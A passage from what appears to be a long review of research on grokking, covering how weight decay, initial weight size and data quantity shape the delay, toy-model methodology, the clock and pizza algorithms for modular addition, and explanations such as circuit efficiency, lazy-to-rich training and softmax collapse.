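Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. In one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113, the time to generalise did vary inversely with weight decay over about a hundredfold range.

If this account is right, researchers should be able to create a delay by starting a network with oversized weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark did so on three kinds of data that don't normally show grokking, using small training sets.

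| Data | Training examples | Initial weights multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (images of handwritten digits) | 1,000 | 9 | Test accuracy improved long after the network had fitted the training set |
| IMDb (film reviews, positive or negative) | 1,000 | 6 | The network fitted the training set within about 100 steps and began to generalise around step 1,000 |
| QM9 (properties of small molecules) | 200 | 3 | Test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000 |

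Models with weights of the usual size showed no such delay. The late improvement on film reviews was also less sharp than in arithmetic. When the training sets were large, training and test loss on reviews and molecules depended on the weight norm in much the same way, so oversized weights could no longer make the two losses diverge.

They also removed the delay on a task where it normally occurs, addition modulo 113. They started a transformer with its weights at 0.8 times their usual size and held the norm there throughout training. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together.

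One of Pope's readers had doubted that anyone could do this on modular addition without first giving the network well-organised symbols. The reader later edited the comment to acknowledge that *Omnigrok* had done so, but added that a fixed norm should still count as regularisation. Memorising takes large weights, so a network that can't have them is under strong pressure to find the rule. This is true, but it broadly fits Pope's claim that better regularisation would prevent the delay.

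Pope's own experiment gives him less support. He trained networks on modular arithmetic with no weight decay, a low learning rate, the whole training set in every step and extra numerical precision, and reported that he could avoid grokking completely. When a reader asked, he explained that the networks had not generalised at all within 30,000 steps. The same network did generalise in that time when he trained it on batches of 50 examples, whose randomness acts as a mild regulariser. The experiment shows that removing regularisation can prevent or delay generalisation, but not that careful tuning makes a network generalise immediately.

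Later work found that factors other than the weight norm also control the delay before a network generalises. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. It still grokked, and its weight norm rose as it did. They could lengthen or eliminate the delay by changing a single number that multiplies the network's output. *Two Speeds of Learning* mentions another case, on MNIST with a modified loss, in which the norm behaved similarly. A shrinking norm therefore can't explain every delay, and explicit regularisation isn't always needed for the network to generalise.

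These counterexamples weaken one explanation of grokking but not Pope's main premise, because they add to the settings that can remove the delay. *Position* (2025) reports that reducing the size of the initial weights relative to the target outputs also removes it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model mathematically and finds that the initial weights, the strength of the signal, the regularisation and the number of examples per input dimension jointly determine whether and when grokking happens.

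### How narrow the conditions are

In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (2023), Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google trained over a thousand tiny networks to find out when grokking occurs. Each network was given strings of thirty 1s and 0s and was trained to predict whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. Because results varied from run to run, the researchers trained nine networks at every combination of settings.

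With too little weight decay, the networks only memorised. With more, they memorised and later generalised. With even more, training and test loss fell together, and with too much, the networks learned nothing. Grokking also required the right amount of data and the right model size, so Pearce and colleagues called it "a contingent phenomenon". They found some settings at which a network began to generalise, went back to memorising and then generalised again.

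The Google sweep includes settings with no delay, as Pope's argument requires. A more recent experiment shows that tuning weight decay alone may not be enough to eliminate the delay. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, or about 1,880 pairs. They compared a transformer with a plain feedforward network, which has no attention heads, and measured the delay from 99% training accuracy to 99% test accuracy. They did three runs at each level of weight decay.

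| Network | Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | None within 400,000 |
| Feedforward | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| Feedforward | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| Feedforward | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| Feedforward | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| Feedforward | 0.002 and above | 0 of 3 | Failed to fit the training set |
| Transformer | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | None within 400,000 |
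| Transformer | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 |
| Transformer | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 |
| Transformer | 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
| Transformer | 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 |
| Transformer | 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

No level of weight decay eliminated the delay in the feedforward network. At the best value, the network still needed about 25,000 more steps to generalise after fitting the training pairs, and doubling that value stopped it from learning anything.

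The transformer was less sensitive to weight decay, generalising in every run with values between 0.1 and 5. Manir and Rupa treat 5 as its best value, but they tried nothing higher, and when they repeated that setting with five runs, the mean delay was 50,800 steps, twice the first estimate. We can safely conclude only that the transformer still had a delay of tens of thousands of steps with weight decay between 0.5 and 5.

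Manir and Rupa chose a training set of 20% because networks with more data generalise without the characteristic delay. "Poorly tuned" is therefore a slightly misleading description, since a researcher can easily correct a bad learning rate, but a shortage of examples may be inherent to the problem. Dropout, a fixed norm or a smaller output multiplier might also have closed the gap in this experiment, but Manir and Rupa didn't test them.

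### The logarithmic time axis

Pope argues that grokking looks sudden in the famous division graph because the axis for training steps is logarithmic, so each equal distance covers ten times as many steps as the one before. By his measurement, the seemingly abrupt climb took up about 80% to 95% of all training steps, depending on where one marks its start and end.

A case simple enough to calculate shows how strong this effect can be. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking can occur in ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features under weight decay. Suppose the correct answer is always zero and the model has more weights than training examples. The examples then constrain only some combinations of the weights, and training soon corrects those. The other combinations keep their random starting values, which spoil the predictions on new inputs.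 Nothing acts on them except weight decay, which at each step multiplies them by

1 − ηλ

where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. If ηλ is 0.00001, the squared error due to these leftover values falls to 90% of its starting level by about step 5,000 and to 10% by about step 115,000. On an ordinary axis this is a long, gentle slope. On a logarithmic axis running from 1 to 1,000,000 it fits into less than a quarter of the width and looks like a cliff.

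This model learns no new features and forms no circuit, so a delayed fall in test loss does not by itself show that a network has discovered anything. Xu and colleagues also proved that a small enough weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long, and showed that suitable settings eliminate it. They conclude that grokking results from particular training conditions and can be avoided without changing the model or the learning algorithm. Their result is the closest thing to a proof of Pope's premise about the delay, though only for a linear model. In their experiments with two-layer neural networks, the delay depended on the settings in a qualitatively similar way.

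Not all grokking is slow, however. The division run had no weight decay, and Pope himself noted that grokking tends to be rapid when there is some. In the modular addition run that Nanda and colleagues analysed, weight decay was strong, and test loss stayed high for about two-thirds of the time the network needed to generalise, then dropped in the last third. The logarithmic axis exaggerates how sudden grokking looks in the best-known plot, but it doesn't account for the networks that the case for sudden learning mainly rests on.

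### Whether good tuning explains the difference

Pope concluded from *Omnigrok* that MNIST doesn't normally show grokking because people have spent years tuning networks for it, and that arithmetic tasks show it because nobody has done the same for them. But Power and colleagues did tune their standard settings, on modular addition and on permutations, before running most of their experiments. They tuned for good generalisation within a limited number of steps rather than for the shortest delay, and they then departed from those settings to produce the extreme division run.

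*Omnigrok* itself offers a different reason for the contrast. Liu and colleagues found that a network can classify handwritten digits fairly well from the raw pixels, so a poor internal representation might only lower its accuracy from 100% to 95%. In modular addition, a poor representation leaves the network no better than chance. The decoder must then learn something like p² separate cases, instead of about p with a good representation, and this takes much larger weights. Standard-sized weights therefore suit MNIST from the start but are too large for the eventual solution to addition. On this account, the task matters as well as the tuning.

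Developers of serious training runs have a lot of money at stake, so they plausibly tune them well, but they tune mainly for average performance over a huge mixture of text. A language model has to learn many different skills under the same weight decay and learning rate, some of them from few examples. Settings that are good on average could be poor for some skills. Pearce and colleagues raise the related possibility that the largest models grok many things at different speeds. Together, these suggestions show that a well-tuned run could still contain delays hidden in its overall loss curve, though neither is evidence that this happens.

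The direct evidence favoured Pope's side when Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) reviewed the question in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. They describe grokking as an edge case of no practical concern in training frontier models. They report that attempts to observe the standard form in realistic settings had failed, and that researchers who produced it on other kinds of data had done so by greatly increasing the size of the initial weights. They also cite Pope's worry that such simplified tasks will give biased results.

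### What remains once the delay has gone

A network that generalises without delay still has to learn the rule. *Towards Understanding Grokking* studies this in an addition experiment. Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. If the network has placed the numbers at equal distances along a line, then 5 and 9 add up to the same position as 6 and 8, and the decoder gives 14 for both. If the positions are haphazard, learning 6 + 8 doesn't help with 5 + 9. In the theory that Liu and colleagues built for this task, the time needed to reach equal spacing depends on how many pairs of sums with the same total the training set contains. A training set with less than about 40% of all the sums usually doesn't force equal spacing.

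The formula for the shrinking norm supports the same conclusion. In the set-up that Liu, Michaud and Tegmark copied from Nanda and colleagues, the learning rate was 0.001 and the weight decay 1, so weight decay alone would cut the weights to a tenth of their size in about 2,300 steps. The original network took about 10,000 steps to generalise. *Omnigrok* attributes the longer wait to the slow improvement of the network's representation, which is the only way the network can proceed once shrinking the weights further would raise the training loss.

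Tuning can therefore bring the training and test curves together without making either gradual, just as extra data did for Nanda and colleagues. In the Google experiment, most weights moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the general one, but test loss dropped sharply when weight decay removed the last connections to the irrelevant digits. That drop depends on the network having memorised first, so better tuning might well remove it. The steep fall that training and test loss share when data is plentiful can't have the same cause.

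Pope accepted that networks sometimes learn abruptly. He praised the analysis of modular addition for connecting grokking to rapid changes elsewhere in machine learning, but he thought more realistic networks offered better examples, such as double descent, the formation of induction heads in language models, and the training of OpenFold, a network that predicts protein shapes. During training, OpenFold's predictions seem to spread from a point to a line, then to a plane and finally into three dimensions. Pope also objected that memorising is the most extreme alternative to learning a rule, and that in realistic training the more interesting question is which of several possible rules a network will learn.

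The drawback of his preference is that nobody has recovered the whole algorithm of a protein model and checked it by removing parts of the network, as researchers did for modular addition. Without such checks, researchers can easily mistake a quantity that happens to follow the curve for an explanation. To make this point, Jeffares and van der Schaar counted how many of a network's weights were prime numbers after rounding, and found that the count accurately tracked test performance through both grokking and double descent. They still recommend studying grokking, as an extreme case that takes little compute and can be used to test theories meant to hold for deep learning in general.

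## The case that toy models yield mechanisms to test, not forecasts

Grokking may be worth studying even if better training would remove the delay. On this more modest view, experiments on a toy model can uncover a mechanism, meaning a set of parts and how they work together to produce a result. Researchers can then look for the same mechanism in a large network. But they can't use the toy model to predict when a large network will acquire an ability, or at what size.

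A common complaint about such experiments is that a toy and a real system may behave alike for entirely different reasons. Ziming Liu, who trained as a physicist and led the work on *Omnigrok*, answers it in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026). The complaint applies even among toy models. Ridge regression and a transformer learning modular addition can both show a late fall in test loss, but only the transformer forms a circuit.

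### Changing one thing at a time

Liu splits a "model" into a network and its data. A physicist can simplify the model of a magnet but not the magnet itself, whereas a machine learning researcher can simplify the network, the data, both or neither, which gives four kinds of research.

| | Simple data | Complex data |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network | Much of machine learning theory | Traditional science, where a simple model has to reproduce complicated observations |
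| Complex network | Realistic language models trained on carefully designed tasks | Mainstream modern AI |

Everything except mainstream modern AI counts as a toy model in this scheme. Modular addition in a one-layer transformer belongs in the top left cell.

As a remedy, Liu proposes interpolation, a series of experiments that moves between the toy model and the real system, in either direction, by changing one feature at a time. If researchers fully understand the toy model and the real system behaves differently, the behaviour must change at some step, and the feature they changed at that step is the one to investigate.

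In one of Liu's examples, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps, behaved oddly on CIFAR-10. A student reproduced the behaviour with a small network and two-dimensional data, but couldn't tell whether the cause was the same. Liu suggested keeping the full image network and cutting the data to ten pictures, one from each category.

Modular addition could also be the start of such a path. A hypothetical version would begin with the network of Nanda and colleagues, trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. At each stage, researchers would measure how long the network takes to solve new sums after fitting the training sums, how steeply the loss falls, and how much removing the network's key frequencies hurts its performance.

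They would start by adding data. Nanda and colleagues have already done this and found that the delay disappears but the steep fall remains.

Next, they would make some of the training answers wrong. The network could fit these only by memorising them, so it would have to keep some memorised answers alongside the circuit instead of clearing them all away. They would then check whether the loss on correct sums still fell steeply.

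They would then also train the same network on other tasks, such as multiplication and copying, and record the loss on each task separately, because the average loss might fall smoothly even if the loss on each task dropped steeply. Finally, they would replace the other tasks with ordinary prose, write the sums as sentences such as "97 plus 30 modulo 113 is 14", and make these sentences rarer from one run to the next. They would keep the size of the network fixed in all these runs and vary it in a separate series.

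Suppose the steep fall still appeared when the network trained on a mixture of tasks, but not when it trained on text. Researchers could go back to the mixture and change only the vocabulary, or only the share of sums. If the fall became gradual but removing the key frequencies still ruined the answers, they would know the network had built the same circuit more slowly. They still wouldn't know when a language model a thousand times larger would learn to add.

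Making the changes in only one order can also mislead, because they interact. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on scarce data, weight decay determined whether the networks memorised or generalised. A network that never sees the same sum twice can't succeed by memorising, so weight decay matters much less. Researchers who added data first might conclude that weight decay hardly matters, while those who removed weight decay first would conclude that it is essential.

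Interpolation also depends on understanding the toy model thoroughly. In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, Liu (2025) complains that researchers tend to move on to realistic systems as soon as a toy model gives the result they wanted.

### What a toy model can explain

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem in older fields. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, distinguish toy models that belong to a well-confirmed theory from those that stand alone. A model of the Sun and a single planet belongs to Newtonian mechanics. It leaves out the other planets, but Newton's laws show how to add them and how they would change the orbit.

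In Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, two kinds of agent live on a grid, and each moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Segregated districts form even if the agents would prefer a mixed city. No established theory predicts how the result would change if the agents also differed in income or didn't know who their neighbours were.

Grokking experiments are closer to Schelling's grid model of segregation than to a model of the Sun and one planet. Researchers have no well-confirmed theory for predicting what will happen when they scale a one-layer network that does addition up to a hundred layers and train it on a trillion words of text, so they have to find out by trying.

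Adding realism to a toy model can make it fit the data better. Reutlinger and colleagues describe an economic model in which agents meet in random pairs, pool their money and split it at random. It reproduces the general shape of real income distributions, and a later version in which agents save part of their money fits the data better. They also describe a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 simulated people, which is probably too complex for researchers to understand. Interpolating between toy models and real language models involves the same trade-off, because each step towards a real language model makes the system harder to understand.

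The least demanding use of a toy model is to show that something is possible. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) describes the philosopher Grüne-Yanoff's view that people can learn something about the world even from a model that resembles nothing real, if its scenario is credible. Such a model provides a counterexample to a belief of the form "Y cannot happen without X". Schelling's grid model, for example, undermined the belief that segregation requires strong racist preferences, though it didn't show how any actual city became segregated.

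Grokking can be used in the same way to show that a network with perfect training scores and chance-level test scores can still be learning something useful. One well-documented network is enough to show this, even if it is very unlike a language model.

A toy model can also show how something could happen by supplying the parts and the steps, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. The analysis of modular addition shows how a network could make hidden progress. A general circuit grows while memorised answers mask it, and weight decay then removes the memorised answers. Researchers who suspect the same process in a language model can look for a part of the network that gives correct answers by itself while the whole network still gets them wrong.

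A how-actually explanation identifies what really produces the result in a particular system. Nanda and colleagues gave one for their own network by editing it. No grokking experiment can give one for a language model, because the evidence has to come from that model.

Suzuki and Sugawara show how demanding this standard is when they ask whether language models explain human language. A model would have to take the same kind of input as people, broadly predict what people do, and have internal workings that correspond to the brain's at a suitable level of detail. Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that current language models don't qualify. A small network would have to pass a similar test to explain a language model.

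Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, suggest that a model might explain systems it hardly resembles, provided it comes with an argument that the differences between them don't affect the behaviour in question. Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, replies that the mathematical method they propose, the renormalisation group, can't supply this argument by itself. Fumagalli (2016), in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, is more sceptical, and objects that defenders of such models don't say which features of the models people are supposed to learn from.

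The work on grokking described so far contains no such argument for language models. The evidence on the delay counts against one, because the delay depends on the amount of data, the weight decay and the size of the initial weights.

Some researchers claim even less for grokking. People on one online forum debated whether it shows how a planning algorithm with its own goals could suddenly appear in a large model. One participant argued that grokking provides no mechanism at all, because the set-ups that produce it differ too much from language model training.

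This participant instead thinks grokking hints that simple solutions that generalise often exist, but don't work until many parts of the network line up. Weight decay, or the randomness of training on small batches, favours these solutions once there is enough data. This hypothesis is about circuits in general rather than the adding circuit in particular. Researchers could test it in a language model by disabling one part of a circuit at a time. If the parts depend on each other, removing any one should destroy most of the benefit of the rest.

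Even a correct mechanism may not provide the numbers needed for a forecast. For example, the *Omnigrok* formula for the delay includes the weight norm at which the network generalises, which the team found by training networks on the same task. The mechanism could carry over to another task even if that number didn't.

### Two algorithms for the same sum

If a small change to a network can make it learn a different algorithm for modular addition, researchers can hardly count on finding the original algorithm in a language model. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested such a change in networks trained on addition modulo 59. It compared a standard one-layer transformer with one that had constant attention, which always gave both numbers equal weight.

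The standard transformer appeared to use Nanda and colleagues' rotation method, which relies on attention to multiply. Zhong and colleagues called this method the clock.

The transformer with constant attention also placed the numbers on circles, but then used a method the team called the pizza. It averages the two positions, which gives a point halfway between them, inside the circle. For all pairs with the same answer, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network finds the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to, and so which slice of the pizza it falls in. Midpoints for the same answer can be on opposite sides of the centre. Taking absolute values removes this difference, and a network can do that with neurons that output zero when their input is negative.

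At frequency k, the pizza multiplies the clock's score for each candidate answer by |cos(πk(a − b)/P)|, which is the midpoint's distance from the centre. This factor is small when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other, so the pizza separates right from wrong answers less clearly for those pairs. Modulo 7, for example, the pairs 4 and 4, 3 and 5, and 2 and 6 all add to 1. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 for the first pair, 0.62 for the second and only 0.22 for the third. Other frequencies make up for this. If the network adds the scores at frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the right answer for 2 and 6 gets 1.75, and no wrong answer gets more than 0.22.

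Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the trained network. When they kept only one of its circles, accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between the inputs. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. The standard transformer reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with a single circle didn't depend on the difference between the inputs. In the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula about 75%.

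The team, which included Liu, then blended constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions and trained a network with each blend. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks of width 128 switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm at a fairly sharp point. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to switch, probably because extra width helps the other layers more than attention. Both algorithms gave perfect accuracy, so test scores alone would not have revealed the switch.

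Many networks used neither algorithm. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two, three or four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study. Adding a layer or two is a very small step towards a language model, but the algorithms that the team had worked out did not describe most of these deeper networks.

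### Whether networks converge on the same circuits

Universality is the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar tasks form similar circuits. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue that lessons from small networks will transfer to large ones if the hypothesis holds, and that otherwise researchers should concentrate on automated tools that can analyse large models directly.

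They tested it on groups. A group is a set of actions, such as shuffles of five objects or turns and flips of a polygon, in which doing two actions in a row has the same effect as a single action in the set. Given two actions, the network had to output that single action. Modular addition is one example, because adding a number amounts to turning a clock hand.

The team trained two architectures on seven groups, with four runs each, and proposed one algorithm for all of them. In this algorithm, the network represents each of the two input actions as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. It then chooses the action whose matrix matches the product. Each group has several suitable sets of matrices, just as modular addition has several frequencies.

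According to Chughtai and colleagues, every network used this algorithm. In 50 runs of the same architecture on the 120 shuffles of five objects, most networks learned two sets of matrices, while some learned more. The sets, and the order in which networks learned them, varied between runs.

Networks usually first learned the set that records only whether a shuffle takes an even or an odd number of swaps, which narrows the answer to 60 of the 120 possibilities. The most closely studied network learned this set by about epoch 250, but it learned the four-by-four matrices that it mainly used to compute its answers only around epoch 50,000.

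Chughtai and colleagues conclude that networks share a family of circuits, which they call weak universality. They found evidence against strong universality, in which every network would learn the same circuits. Even when two networks had the same architecture, the circuits in one were a poor guide to which circuits the other would learn. This supports the idea that toy models yield mechanisms to test rather than forecasts, though they did not test larger models on practical tasks.

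The shared algorithm itself is in dispute. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Stander and colleagues later analysed networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different method. That method relies on cosets, equal-sized blocks into which a group can be divided.

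Chughtai and colleagues tested their explanation by editing the network. Removing the product of the four-by-four matrices raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. An edit like this can show that a network depends on certain patterns in its activity, but two different explanations of how it uses those patterns may both fit the result.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single strategy. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and combining a few frequencies leaves one candidate. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The researchers found the strategy in networks with one to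 four layers, and the number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that networks learn the clock in practice. They studied all the neurons that share a frequency as a group, rather than one at a time. In a comparison based on 703 trained models, neurons in transformers with ordinary attention responded most strongly to nearly the same inputs as neurons in transformers with constant attention. They also examined a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues and found that the inputs to a group of its neurons formed a flat disc, as the pizza method predicts, and that the neurons responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together.

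These findings cover only modular addition, and the disagreement is partly about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search procedure that programmers can implement in several ways. The general strategy is the better guide for finding addition in a language model, because it describes more networks. The details still matter for predicting mistakes, since the two networks Zhong and colleagues compared failed on different sums when reduced to a single circle.

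### AI agents and 108 ways to speed up grokking

Researchers can also let AI systems search for mechanisms. Liu's *Discovering 108 tricks to accelerate grokking* (2026) describes AI agents that monitored more than 100 quantities during grokking, including statistics of the weights, gradients and internal representations. The agents used the most relevant quantities to propose hypotheses and new training strategies. They then tested whether generalisation came sooner, and found 108 changes that worked.

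Changing a quantity is a better test of its importance than observing that it tracks performance. Jeffares and van der Schaar's count of prime-numbered weights tracked test performance well, but there is no reason to expect that pushing a network's weights towards primes would make it generalise sooner.

A change that speeds up grokking may be of little use elsewhere. If it works only by clearing memorised answers sooner, it won't help a network that generalises without delay. Liu calls grokking a starting point and names other training tasks as a next step, but reports no tests of the 108 changes outside grokking.

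## What causes the delay, and whether large training runs share the cause

Grokking can model large training runs only if the cause of delayed generalisation in small networks also operates in large ones. Experiments support several explanations of the delay. These depend on different features of the training set-up, some of which ordinary pretraining lacks.

### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay as a competition between two circuits. The explanation starts with how a network becomes confident under weight decay.

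A network gives each candidate answer a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the right answer scores 2 and the only wrong answer scores 0, the right answer gets a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. Doubling both scores raises the probability to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.018, although the network's answer hasn't changed. Once a network gets every training example right, training can therefore keep lowering the loss just by enlarging the scores. This usually means enlarging the weights, while weight decay pushes them toward zero.

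Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from a small weight norm. They argue that grokking happens when a network can fit its training set either by memorising or by learning a rule, and the rule is more efficient but slower to learn. The network therefore memorises first. As the rule's circuit grows, training can lower the sum of training loss and weight penalty by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorised answers. Test loss falls once the rule dominates.

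Whether the rule is more efficient than memorising depends on the number of training examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching a given level of confidence by memorising adds 2 to the squared weight norm for every example, while the rule adds 600 however many examples there are, because it already covers new examples. Memorising then adds less to the squared norm until there are 300 examples, after which the rule adds less.

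| Training examples | Squared norm if memorised | Squared norm with the rule | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 600 | Memorising |
| 300 | 600 | 600 | Equal |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 600 | The rule |

The two penalties are equal at 600 / 2 = 300 examples, which is the critical dataset size in this case. Weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same λ, so changing λ doesn't change the critical dataset size.

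The number of training examples changes how hard training pushes towards the rule. With λ = 0.001 and 1,000 examples, switching from memorising to the rule cuts the penalty by 1.4, from 2 to 0.6. With 310 examples, it cuts the penalty by only 0.02. A weaker push near the threshold would help explain why the delay gets longer as data gets scarcer, although Varma and colleagues list the steepness of that increase as an open puzzle.

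The researchers tested the logic in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables, one correct everywhere and the other correct only on the training set. Training adjusted how strongly each table contributed to the answer. With all the conditions in place, test loss fell late. When the researchers made the correct table less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables could grow equally fast, it fell without a delay. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them, since the researchers built the conditions in.

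They then measured the norm that real transformers trained on addition modulo 113 needed to produce scores of a given size. They trained some networks on random answers, so that those networks could only memorise. They trained others on large training sets to make them rely on the rule, and checked that over 95% of the output matched the rotation method. The memorising networks needed a larger norm as the training set grew, while the norm of the others stayed the same. Both norms varied considerably between random starts.

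The explanation doesn't say why the rule is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues leave that question open too.

### Forgetting and partial generalisation

If the critical dataset size is real, a network that has already learned the rule should stop using it when memorising becomes more efficient. Varma and colleagues trained transformers on the full table of 12,769 sums, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy stayed perfect on the sums still used for training but fell from 100% to almost zero on the others, an effect they call ungrokking.

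Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but here the researchers only removed examples. Accuracy fell sharply around a particular dataset size, which was almost the same at every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts. They found similar forgetting in other arithmetic and permutation tasks, and in most of these the threshold didn't depend on weight decay either.

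This seems to conflict with Power and colleagues' finding that weight decay more than halved the data needed to learn the permutation table. But they limited the number of training steps, so weight decay may have sped up generalisation enough for it to happen within the limit, without changing which solution was more efficient.

Near the threshold, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network might end up with a mixture of both, though the theory doesn't require it. Varma and colleagues looked for such mixtures in 200 runs, with between 1,500 and 2,050 training sums. At least six runs ended with clear partial generalisation, which they call semi-grokking. In one of these, test accuracy rose late in training but only to 83%. In many other runs, test accuracy paused partway for millions of epochs. One run stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs and then reached 100%, perhaps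 because the network had learned a more efficient version of the rule.

The two experiments give different thresholds. A network starting from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 training sums, but networks that had already learned the rule kept about 70% with 800 to 1,000. If the threshold depended only on how efficient each solution is, the starting point shouldn't matter. Varma and colleagues accept that a single critical dataset size is too simple, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

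The theory's quantitative predictions have also fared worse than its qualitative ones. In a later online discussion, one of the researchers said that their quantitative attempts had mostly failed. For example, they had expected a circuit's norm and its scores to follow a power law, but nearly all their evidence went against it, though they may have been measuring the wrong thing. The researcher also said the work was less useful for AI alignment than the team had hoped.

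Some losses of generalisation don't fit this theory. Prakash and Martin, in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Very late in training, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect, with and without weight decay. The training set hadn't shrunk, so a change in the relative efficiency of memorising can't be the reason.

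The theory's biggest gap, which Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that it doesn't explain grokking without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent already tends to find efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this tendency.

### From fixed to changing features

Kumar and colleagues accept that a network first finds a poor solution and later a better one, but they disagree that the better one needs smaller weights. Their explanation concerns features, the quantities that a network computes from its input and combines into an answer. If the weights w stay close enough to their random starting values w₀, the output for an input x is approximately

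f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where ∇f lists how much the output responds to a small change in each weight. In this regime, called lazy training, the network keeps the features it started with and learns only how to combine them. In rich training, the features themselves change to suit the task.

Grokking can occur when the starting features are good enough to fit the training set but not to generalise. Kumar and colleagues studied a task in which the answer depends on the square of the input along one hidden direction. For an input with D dimensions, the number of examples needed to learn the task grows with D² if the network's features are fixed, and roughly with D if the network adapts them. Between those amounts, a network with fixed features can fit the examples without finding the hidden direction.

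The network failed to generalise with 50 training examples, grokked with 120, and showed no delay with 500. Test loss rose early because the network was using straight-line patterns from its random features, and fell later as its weights lined up with the hidden direction.

A multiplier on the network's output controls how lazy training is. When it is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change. Setting the multiplier to 0.15 removed the delay in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. In another test on the same task, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising the multiplier from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps because it forces the features to change.

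A change from lazy to rich training explains grokking with no weight decay and a rising norm better than circuit efficiency does. But it doesn't obviously explain why a network that has learned good features would lose them below a certain dataset size. It is also an incomplete explanation for transformers, because the modular addition network trained with weight decay soon stopped behaving like a lazy one but still generalised late. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the change can cause grokking but isn't the only possible cause.

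In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) point to the effective learning rate as what makes the features change. This rate is the size of each update relative to the size of the weights, so shrinking the weights or taking larger steps raises it. They trained a transformer on 20% of the sums modulo 117 and repeatedly rescaled its weights to keep the norm roughly constant. The transformer generalised quickly and reliably without the strong weight decay that an unconstrained network needed.

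Raising the learning rate could also trigger grokking on demand. After several hundred thousand steps at a low rate, raising it to 0.01 made the network generalise, while 0.001 was too low. Keeping the norm constant, however, stopped working when the network included layer normalisation, a standard component of language models that rescales the signals between layers. Applying weight decay to that component's scale settings made it work again.

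### Runaway scores and rounding error

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, start from the same fact as Varma and colleagues, that a network with perfect training accuracy can still lower its loss by enlarging its scores. They found that after this point the updates mostly enlarge the scores by stretching the weights in the direction they already point, which makes the network more confident without learning anything new.

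Without weight decay, the scores eventually become too large for the computer's arithmetic. At standard 32-bit precision, adding a number smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 gives exactly 1. When the right answer's score is 16 points above a wrong one's, the wrong answer adds less than that to the softmax sum, so it is lost to rounding. Once this happens to every wrong answer, the computed loss is exactly zero, and training on that example no longer raises the right answer's score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

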